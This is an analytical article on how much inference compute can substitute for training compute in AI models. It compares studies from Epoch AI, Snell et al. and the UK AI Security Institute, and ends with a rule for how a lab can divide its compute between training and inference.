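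In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI repeated and extended these experiments and found that the rate depends on how well the agent plays. For weak agents, saving one order of magnitude of training compute required slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute. For strong agents, 1.1 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced 1.6 of training compute, or about 0.7 for each order of magnitude saved. Jones's figure lies between the two. At perfect play the tradeoff disappeared, because enlarging the network was not enough without search.

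### Five techniques compared

Villalobos and Atkinson also fitted curves to published results for other techniques. They counted a trade as efficient as long as each further tenfold increase in one kind of compute saved at least a sixth of an order of magnitude of the other. In the simplified example above, a lab would reach that limit after cutting training compute sixfold and increasing inference compute 64-fold.

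The table gives the largest trade found between training and inference compute for each technique, in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's later article *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces the table in full and uses the exchange rate to divide a lab's budget.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | As models grow, the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the ratio of data to model size | 1.2 | 0.7 | stays the same |
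| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | vanishes near perfect play |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | widens slightly |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 | 6 | widens |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 1 | 1.45 | stays the same |
| Chain of thought | not measured | not measured | unknown |

The two maximums in a row can come from different curves, so dividing one by the other doesn't always give an exchange rate. The row for tree search seems to imply a rate of 1, although the measured rates were 1.6 and 0.7.

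Unlike the other techniques, changing the data ratio and pruning use more training compute to save inference compute. A compute-optimal model already uses the least training compute for its loss, so changing its data ratio can only increase training compute. Overtraining a smaller model with about 16 times the training compute reduces inference compute per token about fivefold at the same loss. Pruning means removing the smallest weights and training again, usually in several rounds. Removing 90% of the weights, 20% at a time, takes about 4.5 times the original training compute and reduces inference compute tenfold. However, the pruning data came from image models, and Villalobos and Atkinson suspected that overfitting explained why larger models seemed to benefit more.

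One estimate for repeated sampling uses results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind model for programming contests. If a test suite can check every attempt, a much weaker model can reach the target score by making more attempts. If the system may submit only ten programs, a filter has to choose them, and it sometimes discards correct ones. The score then levels off as the number of samples grows, and a model trained with less than about a tenth of the compute can't catch up by sampling more.

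Inference compute can replace the most training compute when verifying answers takes little compute, but it has to grow much more than the training compute it replaces. Replacing a 1,000-fold increase in training compute takes a million-fold increase in inference compute. For smaller models, the fitted curves gave a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in inference compute for a 100-fold increase in training compute. Near perfect accuracy, they gave a million-fold increase in inference compute for a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

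Estimates at the extreme of this trade-off are uncertain because they extrapolate the fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and because Minerva's pass@k scores on mathematics problems had levelled off. Pythia-160M later gained from repeated sampling on MATH, which makes that plateau look less general.

Villalobos and Atkinson summarised the trade by type of task:

- For most language tasks, one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute replace about one of training compute.
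- For tasks that need a sequence of reasoning steps or split into easier parts, two to three replace about two.
- For tasks with cheap verification and many cheap attempts, five to six replace three to four.

The first estimate excludes tasks that depend on specific facts or narrow skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. Longer thinking can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

Combining techniques can let inference compute replace more training compute if the techniques work in different ways. In Hex, changing both the network's size and the amount of search saved nearly as much as the sum of the savings from each change alone. The savings from tree search and repeated sampling probably overlap more, because both techniques run the network many times.

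Chain of thought, the method that reasoning models rely on most, is the only one in the table without an exchange rate between inference and training compute. The study appeared more than a year before o1, when people either used chain of thought or didn't, and there was little data on varying its length.

### Benchmark scores of recent models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) used public data to estimate the rate at which inference compute replaces training compute in recent models. The aim was to learn whether developers could get around legal limits on training compute by using more inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla matched benchmark runs from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The runs were sorted into groups by training compute and into ranges by the number of tokens used,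 and the ten best scores in each range were averaged. Groups with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

Ruiloba Portilla states that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The figure comes from the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed a total of 111,300 tokens across the whole benchmark, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

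The two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. A rate of 1.4 would mean a factor of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens for the less trained models. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the gap between neighbouring groups was about one order of magnitude.

Token counts also don't measure compute directly, because a smaller model uses less compute for each token. If both groups were compute-optimal, ten times the training compute would mean about 3.2 times the parameters. The less trained models would then use 14.4/3.2, or about 4.5, times the inference compute, a rate of only 0.66. Real models may differ less in size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b but only 1.4 times the active parameters. If model size grew that slowly with training compute, the rate would be about 1.0.

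A rate of 0.7 to 1.0 would make inference compute a better substitute than most of the earlier evidence suggests. But this comparison uses models that companies happened to release, which differ in several ways that could distort the result.

The most serious problem is that the two groups probably contain different kinds of model. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 111,300 tokens is at most about 560 per question, which is short for a reasoning model. The less trained group used up to about 8,100 tokens per question. The comparison may therefore be between large models with little RL and smaller models with a lot of it, in which case some of the apparent benefit of extra tokens comes from RL.

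Release dates also skew the comparison, because newer models usually get more out of the same training compute, thanks to better data and methods. Inference compute looks more effective than it is if the models with less training are newer, and less effective if they are older. Some small models, such as s1, were also trained on text written by larger ones, and the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted in the smaller one's total.

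Each group covers half an order of magnitude, so a model labelled 10²⁴ and one labelled 10²⁵ could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The same token counts would give a rate of 2.3 if the difference were 0.5 and 0.8 if it were 1.5. For most closed models, the training compute is also an estimate, and Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the errors are large enough to affect the result.

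Averaging the ten best runs in each token range creates another problem, because a line through those averages connects different models. The line can flatten just because the models that generate the most tokens are not the best ones. The flattening that Ruiloba Portilla found in every half-year of releases is therefore only weak evidence that any particular model would have stopped improving with more tokens.

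### Two models released together

The two gpt-oss models avoid some of these problems. OpenAI released them on the same day, and each can run at several levels of reasoning effort. The smaller has 3.6 billion active parameters and the larger 5.1 billion.

The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from longer thinking depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's for each tenfold increase in tokens. On τ²-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more.

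The smaller model needs some multiple of the larger one's tokens to reach the same score, and that multiple depends on the target score. It would be constant if the two models' scores rose along parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. On SciCode the lines move apart, so the multiple grows as the target score rises. On τ²-bench they move closer together, so the multiple shrinks.

As both models thought for longer, the smaller one tended to fall further behind on harder benchmarks, though the pattern was not exact. These slopes conflict with Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference compute replaces training compute most effectively on harder tasks. In 2024, Snell and colleagues had reported a similar disadvantage for smaller models on hard mathematics problems.

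The figure of 5.15 is uncertain because each slope comes from just two points, low and high effort, and a small error in a nearly flat slope can change the ratio a lot. The two models also differ in both size and training compute, so the comparison can't show whether size or training compute made the larger model better at using tokens.

### What replaces 100 times the training compute

The table converts each estimate to a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, which is roughly the increase between successive GPT generations. A rate r becomes 100 to the power r, so Jones's 15-fold saving for each factor of ten becomes 15 × 15 = 225.

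| Evidence | Exchange rate | Inference compute that replaces 100× training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 1.18 | 225× |
| Epoch AI, tasks with sequential reasoning | 1 to 1.5 | 100× to 1,000× |
| Epoch AI, programming with cheap verification, smaller models | 1.5 to 2 | 1,000× to 10,000× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 1.4 in tokens | 630× the tokens, or 60× to 300× the FLOP |
| Ruiloba Portilla, rate from the token counts | 1.16 in tokens | 210× the tokens, or 20× to 100× the FLOP |

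In the last two rows, the lower FLOP figure assumes compute-optimal models, and the higher one assumes that model size grows with training compute as it did between the gpt-oss models. Both rows also extrapolate to two orders of magnitude from a measurement that covers one. Because the curves bend upwards, the true requirement is probably higher.

Ord estimates that it takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute to replace a 100-fold increase in training compute, and credits both Jones and the 2023 Epoch AI study. This is the right order of magnitude but on the high side, since Jones's result gives 225 and 1,000 is the top of Epoch AI's range for reasoning tasks. In an earlier essay for Forethought, Ord wrote that one order of magnitude of inference compute is often worth between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. He suggested 0.7 as a rule of thumb, which gives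 about 720.

Part of the spread comes from whether people count tokens or FLOP. A model given 1,000 times its usual inference compute writes 1,000 times as many tokens. But a compute-optimal model with 100 times the training compute uses about ten times as much compute per token, so the smaller model's long answer takes only about 100 times the FLOP of the larger model's short one.

Ord's estimate that RL compute must increase a million-fold to match one GPT generation comes from squaring 1,000. Squaring 225 instead gives about 50,000, which is still a very large increase but about 20 times smaller.

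For reasoning tasks whose answers are hard to check, a reasonable central estimate is that matching a model trained with 100 times the compute takes a few hundred times the inference compute. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of three or more in either direction, and on some tasks no amount of inference compute would be enough.

### Where the trade stops

Extra training can reduce the number of positions an agent searches or the number of attempts a model makes, but not below one. After that, it reduces inference compute only if it lets the lab use a smaller model or a shorter answer.

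Additional inference compute eventually stops helping. In Epoch AI's curves, this happens after about a 28-fold increase (1.45 orders of magnitude) when only a few answers can be checked. For a chain of thought, the limit depends on the model's compute extrapolation. No published study has measured a full curve of equal performance for reasoning models by varying both kinds of compute while keeping the training recipe fixed.

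These limits matter when the exchange rate is applied to very large increases in inference compute. Forethought's essay describes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. This roughly matches the 0.7 rule, by which four orders of magnitude more inference compute would replace 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. But the rule would have to hold over that whole range, and in the 2023 study only repeated sampling with easily verified answers did so. The same essay warns that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the compute might be unable to use most of it.

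As evidence that the limits are receding, the essay notes that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model at the time, on the ARC-AGI puzzles without reaching a plateau. Those results come from several models with different training, so they don't show that one model kept improving over the whole range. Ruiloba Portilla's data do suggest that the limits have receded somewhat, because on most of the benchmarks the best-scoring model in each half-year generally used more tokens than the best one before it. The main exception was the long-document test.

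## Which tasks gain from longer thinking and which need a stronger model

An estimate of how much inference compute can substitute for training compute is an average over very different tasks. On some tasks, a model that works for longer can match a much larger one, while on others the extra time adds almost nothing. The evidence about which tasks benefit seems contradictory at first. An influential 2024 experiment found that hard questions need more pre-training, but evaluations from 2026 found that larger inference budgets help on long, hard tasks in particular.

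### An equal-compute test on mathematics

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a lab with a fixed amount of compute should train a larger model or let a smaller one work for longer. They used competition problems from MATH to compare a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training text. The larger model gave one answer to each problem. The smaller one either revised its answer repeatedly or searched through partial solutions, guided by a scoring model. The team had to fine-tune the smaller model to revise its answers, because prompting alone didn't produce useful revisions.

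The extra inference compute that the smaller model may use follows from the 6ND and 2ND rules. Let the larger model have M times the parameters, so that its training and inference both take M times the compute. If the smaller model uses K times its normal inference compute, the totals are equal when

K = M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens generated over the model's life divided by the number of pre-training tokens. A small R means that the lab saves a large training run and can spread the saving over few answers. With a large R, the smaller model gets little more than the 14-fold allowance that comes from its size.

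The team sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts. The paper's conference version, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (2025), groups the revision results into three difficulty levels. The percentages below are the relative change in accuracy from using the smaller model with revisions instead of the larger model. K uses M = 14.

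| R | K | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | +21.6% | +27.8% | +11.8% |
| 0.79 | 63 | +16.7% | +3.5% | −11.9% |
| 22 | 16 | +5.4% | −24.3% | −37.2% |

Revisions beat the larger model on easy problems at every ratio, but on hard problems only when the lab expected to generate few tokens. Search did worse, beating the larger model in three of the nine combinations, tying in one and losing in five.

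The formula for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, explains much of this. Suppose a perfect verifier checks every attempt. If the smaller model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 56% chance of solving it in 16 attempts and is nearly certain to solve it in 258. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 2.5% chance even with 258. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no method made much progress with up to 256 attempts.

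The comparison somewhat favors the smaller model. The larger model got no extra inference compute, though it might have benefited from some, and the compute totals exclude the 2,048 attempts per problem used to measure difficulty. Snell and colleagues also found that the best method depends on a problem's difficulty. Easy problems gained most from revising one answer, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

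Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derived a similar pattern mathematically for a much simpler system. A statistical model guesses a number k times, and a judge picks a guess close to its own estimate. If the judge's estimate is exactly right, the expected squared error eventually falls in proportion to 1/k², so doubling the guesses divides it by four. If the estimate is far off, extra guesses eventually increase the error, because one of them is more likely to match the wrong estimate. They also proved that the advantage of more guesses over more training data shrinks as the task gets harder.

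Later experiments support the finding that small models can beat larger ones on mathematics when the method suits them. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1. The best method again depended on the model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem. Some of these models come from different developers, so size is not the only difference between them.

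Extra computation doesn't always help, though. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) passed each token through some of a trained model's layers twice, which raised the compute per token by 25% to 29%. Only the smallest model they tested, with 0.8 billion parameters, used the extra compute better than the same model without the loop. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters showed no significant gain. The tests still had room for a stronger model to improve, since the 9-billion model scored up to 13 points above the 4-billion one.

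### Larger token budgets on seven benchmarks

PaLM 2 answered short questions without tools, whereas *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested models that can work through a task for millions of tokens. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

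In the main experiment, each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. After each submission, the model received either feedback on the answer (whether it was right, or a partial score) or only confirmation that the answer had been saved, depending on the condition. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when the text grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part.

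The table shows how much the average score rose when the team increased the token budget beyond the usual one. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget, to make the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
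| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget increased only slightly. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from a lower starting point of 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The usual budgets for software tasks are already large enough to achieve most of that gain.

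The gains differ widely between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, they spread 10 or 11 points on either side of the average, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each problem is worth about 8 points. The scoring is also generous, because a task counts as solved if any submission was correct. When the team counted only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

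Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Submissions after the first added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it. On FrontierMath, they added 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without. A FrontierMath solution is a program that the model can run and test itself, which may be why outside feedback added less.

Longer work barely improved results on HealthBench. All six models plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked medical knowledge, that the automatic grader may have stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones, or that the setup may not have suited the task. Submitting again did raise the share of replies above a fixed quality threshold by 14 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the first three submissions.

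### What newer models do with a larger budget

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. The team separated the improvement between generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

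Reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the smaller cybersecurity tasks the increase was mostly on harder tasks. Reliability rose on five of the six, and efficiency improved on all but FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models therefore improved mainly by solving more tasks, and solving them more often, rather than by using fewer tokens on the same tasks. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

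AISI's earlier study with the testing company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found a similar change between generations. Older models soon stopped improving as the token budget grew, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from failures. Models released since November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, the average run cost around $10 and none cost more than $60.

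More tokens per run can still be wasteful. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, where few attempts finish, and falls as the budget grows. Past some point it rises again, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

### One long attempt or several shorter ones

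McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total number of tokens among ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At the largest budget, this raised the average score on all five benchmarks, but by very different amounts.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts, same total tokens | Total tokens at which ten attempts do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
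| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the model answers without tools, so a new attempt takes little compute and may take a different approach. A software agent has to read the project and set up its work again in every attempt, so ten attempts are useful only if each has enough tokens to finish this preparation.

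Newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten shorter attempts than with a single long one. The HealthBench gain also depends on picking the best of ten replies, and the physician's scoring guide used to do that in the experiment isn't available outside it.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task with the time a skilled person needs, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. This minimum token count grew with human time as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

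As a rule of thumb, AISI suggests thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These round numbers rise faster than the fitted law allows, so the law's exponent is the better guide to how token needs grow. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of at most 1 gives at most 60 times as many tokens, whereas going from thousands to millions requires at least 100 times as many.

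Human time is a weaker guide to how many tokens a single run will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared agents' token use on coding tasks with experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take. The rank correlation was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. AISI's relationship is probably tighter because it covers a wider range of task lengths and counts only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, which removes much of the waste.

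If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed token budget cuts them off first. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step corporate network attack and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of inference compute and did not plateau in the range tested.

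The budget also affects estimates of how quickly AI is improving. AISI tracks the 80% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model solves with 80% probability. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extended the horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend in this horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If the trend were 60% steeper than that, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months, although the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the 60% comparison.

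The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so the suite leaves little room to measure what a larger budget adds.

The horizon also grew more slowly than the budget, increasing about sevenfold with 20 times the tokens. The power law implies that models would finish tasks at least 20 times as long if running out of tokens were the only obstacle, so they probably fail some longer tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

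### Recalling facts and writing

Longer thinking can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without search or other tools. For most of them, longer thinking didn't consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting and scored almost the same.

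Longer thinking often produced more false answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer after shorter thinking. In one example, its reasoning started with "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details, and ended with a fairly confident answer. Two other models made fewer errors when they thought for longer, but mostly because they declined to answer more often.

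Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with information theory. If a fact can't be inferred from anything else, the only information a model has about it is in the question and the model's weights. Further computation can help the model retrieve that information but can't add to it. Consistent with this, they found that models could do better with thinking turned on than with it off, but that thinking for longer added little. A model that doesn't know the fact needs more training on relevant text or a tool for looking it up.

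There is less evidence about writing, which none of the seven benchmarks in the 2026 study measures directly. HealthBench comes closest because it grades free-form replies, and its plateau suggests that essays would gain less than programs. But good medical replies also depend on knowledge, so the result may not carry over to essays. AISI concludes that extra compute generally helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

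### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant probability statements or computer code, and asked how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80% when it was code.

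Longer reasoning also made Claude Opus 4 worse at predicting students' grades from their habits. At first it relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data, but with longer reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed the problem. OpenAI's o3 resisted irrelevant details but had trouble with trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes, apparently because it applied the complicated solutions it had learned for those paradoxes.

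The strength of this evidence depends on how the team varied the length of reasoning. In some tests it asked the model for a particular amount. In others it sampled five answers to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones. The most dramatic result, DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30%, appeared only in the second kind of test. As with s1, the longer answers may be the ones in which the model was already struggling. The decline for Claude Opus 4 is more convincing because it appeared under both methods.

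The team designed these tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer. The results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

Later results suggest the problem remained in 2026. On HealthBench, models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues often gave a good reply and then replaced it with a worse one. The 2024 revision model had similarly turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones when run without a safeguard. On coding tasks, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that accuracy didn't rise steadily with token use, though there too the harder problems may have caused the longer runs. Keeping earlier answers and choosing among them, as Snell's team did with a vote or a scoring model, reduces the damage.

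### Why the 2024 and 2026 results seem to conflict

The 2024 and 2026 studies define difficulty differently. In Snell's experiment, a problem is hard if the model almost never solves it, while in AISI's analysis of token needs, a task is demanding if it takes a person a long time. A long task may still consist entirely of steps that the model can do.

Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checking, it gets all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). If it can check each step and repeat the failures, it will nearly always finish, and needs only about 56 steps on average, counting repeats (50/0.9). A task with a single step that the model gets right 0.5% of the time looks equally hard in a test that allows one attempt and no checking, but it needs about 200 tries on average. If the model has no chance of getting the step right, no number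 of tries is enough.

Data on many models also show that a task's length and its difficulty are different. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed as the time people needed went from 2 to 30 minutes, but it rose steadily with human time outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

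The models had also changed. PaLM 2 couldn't usefully revise its work without special training, and it had no tools in the experiment. The models from 2025 and 2026 had learned through RL to reason at length, and in the software and cybersecurity tests they could run commands and see the results. A newer model can now work step by step through many tasks that an older model could only have guessed at, checking its work and repeating steps as needed.

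Snell's finding still holds for tasks that are too hard for a model. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, levelled off well short of the goal, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. Newer models got much further on the same task. The task was both long and too difficult for Sonnet 4.5, so the model needed better training as well as more tokens.

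### Substitutes and complements

Training and inference compute are substitutes on a task if more of one makes additional amounts of the other less useful, and complements if it makes them more useful. The rate at which a lab can trade one for the other at equal performance doesn't determine which they are, because such a trade may be possible even when better training makes each additional inference token more useful.

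Repeated sampling shows how both can be true. The table shows how much a model gains from making 100 attempts instead of one, with a perfect verifier, for different probabilities of solving the problem on each attempt.

| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance in 100 attempts | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 63% | 62 |
| 10% | 100% | 90 |
| 50% | 100% | 50 |
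| 90% | 100% | 10 |

When training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.1% to 1%, extra attempts become far more valuable, so training and inference compute are complements. When training raises that chance from 50% to 90%, extra attempts add less, so the two are substitutes. With 100 attempts, they switch from complements to substitutes at a success rate of about 4.5% per attempt.

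The 2026 results follow this pattern fairly well. On long cybersecurity tasks and FrontierMath, newer models gained more from large token budgets, as expected if the two are complements. On TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam, newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting because they solved more tasks on the first try. Each comparison covers only a few models, so the exact trends are uncertain.

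It is also unclear which part of training makes inference compute more useful. Newer models usually differ from older ones in pre-training, RL and training data all at once, and McFadyen and colleagues didn't compare their training compute. Ruiloba Portilla sorted models by training compute and found that those with more scored higher at every token budget, but that could be true whether training and inference compute were substitutes or complements. The comparison of the two gpt-oss models is closer to a direct test. The larger model tended to gain more from extra tokens on harder benchmarks, which is consistent with pre-training and inference compute being complements near the limit of what a model can do, although one pair of models isn't enough to establish this.

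## How a lab can divide its compute between training and inference

Exchange rates between training and inference compute apply to one task at a time, so a lab must also estimate how many tasks the model will handle before dividing its whole budget.

### When inference catches up with training

By the 6ND and 2N rules, a model's total inference compute matches its training compute once it has processed S tokens, where

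2NS = 6ND, so S = 3D

The number of parameters cancels, so a small model and a large one trained on the same amount of text reach this point after the same number of inference tokens. A model that thinks longer on each task reaches it after fewer tasks. If it was trained on 10 trillion tokens, it reaches this point after 30 billion tasks of 1,000 tokens each, or 3 billion tasks of 10,000.

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI compared this with the roughly 10 trillion tokens in a training set of the time. At that rate, a single model would generate three times as many tokens as its training set in 300 days, which would take about as much compute as training it. OpenAI's yearly inference and training compute were therefore probably similar. The comparison is rough because OpenAI spread those tokens over models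 of different sizes.

### The allocation rule

Epoch AI argues that a lab that keeps its costs down should be expected to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Suppose a lab uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) on training and 100 on inference, and a tenfold increase in either makes up for a tenfold cut in the other. If the lab uses ten times the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute, performance stays the same, but the total falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20 (10 + 10).

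The general rule takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute. (These are not the α and β of the loss formula.) Starting from training compute T and total inference compute I, the lab can move to

10^(−βt) × T for training and 10^(αt) × I for inference

without changing performance, where t sets the size and direction of the move. If the starting point is already the cheapest, a tiny move in either direction must leave the total unchanged. The derivative of the total with respect to t is therefore zero at t = 0, which gives

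αI = βT

So the lab should spend a share α/(α + β) of its compute on training and β/(α + β) on inference. The exchange rate r is α/β, so the training share is r/(1 + r). Exchange rates refer to compute per task, but total inference compute changes by the same factor if the number of tasks stays fixed.

In Epoch AI's worked example, a lab has 300 zettaFLOP to divide between training and inference, and it can keep performance the same by cutting inference compute two orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude it adds to training. If it starts with 150 zettaFLOP for each, it can raise training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude, to about 189 zettaFLOP, and cut inference compute by 0.2, to about 95. This lowers the total to about 283 zettaFLOP. If it starts from the recommended split of 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to about 315, with 252 for training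 and 63 for inference.

The table applies the rule to the exchange rates that researchers have measured.

| Evidence | Exchange rate | Share for training |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, strong Hex agents | 0.7 | 41% |
| Jones, Hex | 1.18 | 54% |
| Epoch AI, tasks with sequential reasoning | 1 to 1.5 | 50% to 60% |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 1.4 in tokens | 58% |
| Epoch AI, programming with cheap verification, smaller models | 1.5 to 2 | 60% to 67% |

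All of these are within about 17 percentage points of an even split. Training would take ten times as much compute as inference only if the exchange rate were 10, which is far above any rate in the table.

Small departures from the best split also waste little compute. At an exchange rate of 1, a lab that splits its compute 60–40 uses only 2% more than it needs to, and one that splits it 70–30 uses 9% more. The excess rises to 25% at 80–20 and 67% at 90–10. A lab therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the exchange rate to choose a good split, which matters because the available estimates are uncertain.

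The same reasoning applies to RL compute alone. Ord reads the o1 charts as showing that increasing inference compute 100-fold helps as much as increasing RL compute 10,000-fold, an exchange rate of 0.5. A lab that accepted this rate would use half as much compute for RL as for inference.

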